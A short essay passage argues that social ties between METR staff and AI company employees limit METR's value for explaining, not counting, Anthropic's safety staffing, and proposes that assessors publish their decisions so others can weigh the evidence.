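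An assessor's independence matters more for explaining safety staffing than for counting it. Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic and quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. These ties are a problem here because the circle of people around AI safety is itself a possible cause of safety staffing. An assessor from that circle could count safety researchers as well as anyone, but might readily believe that the researchers were there because of the founders' convictions. It would therefore be better for assessors to publish the decisions and let other people estimate the likelihood ratios.
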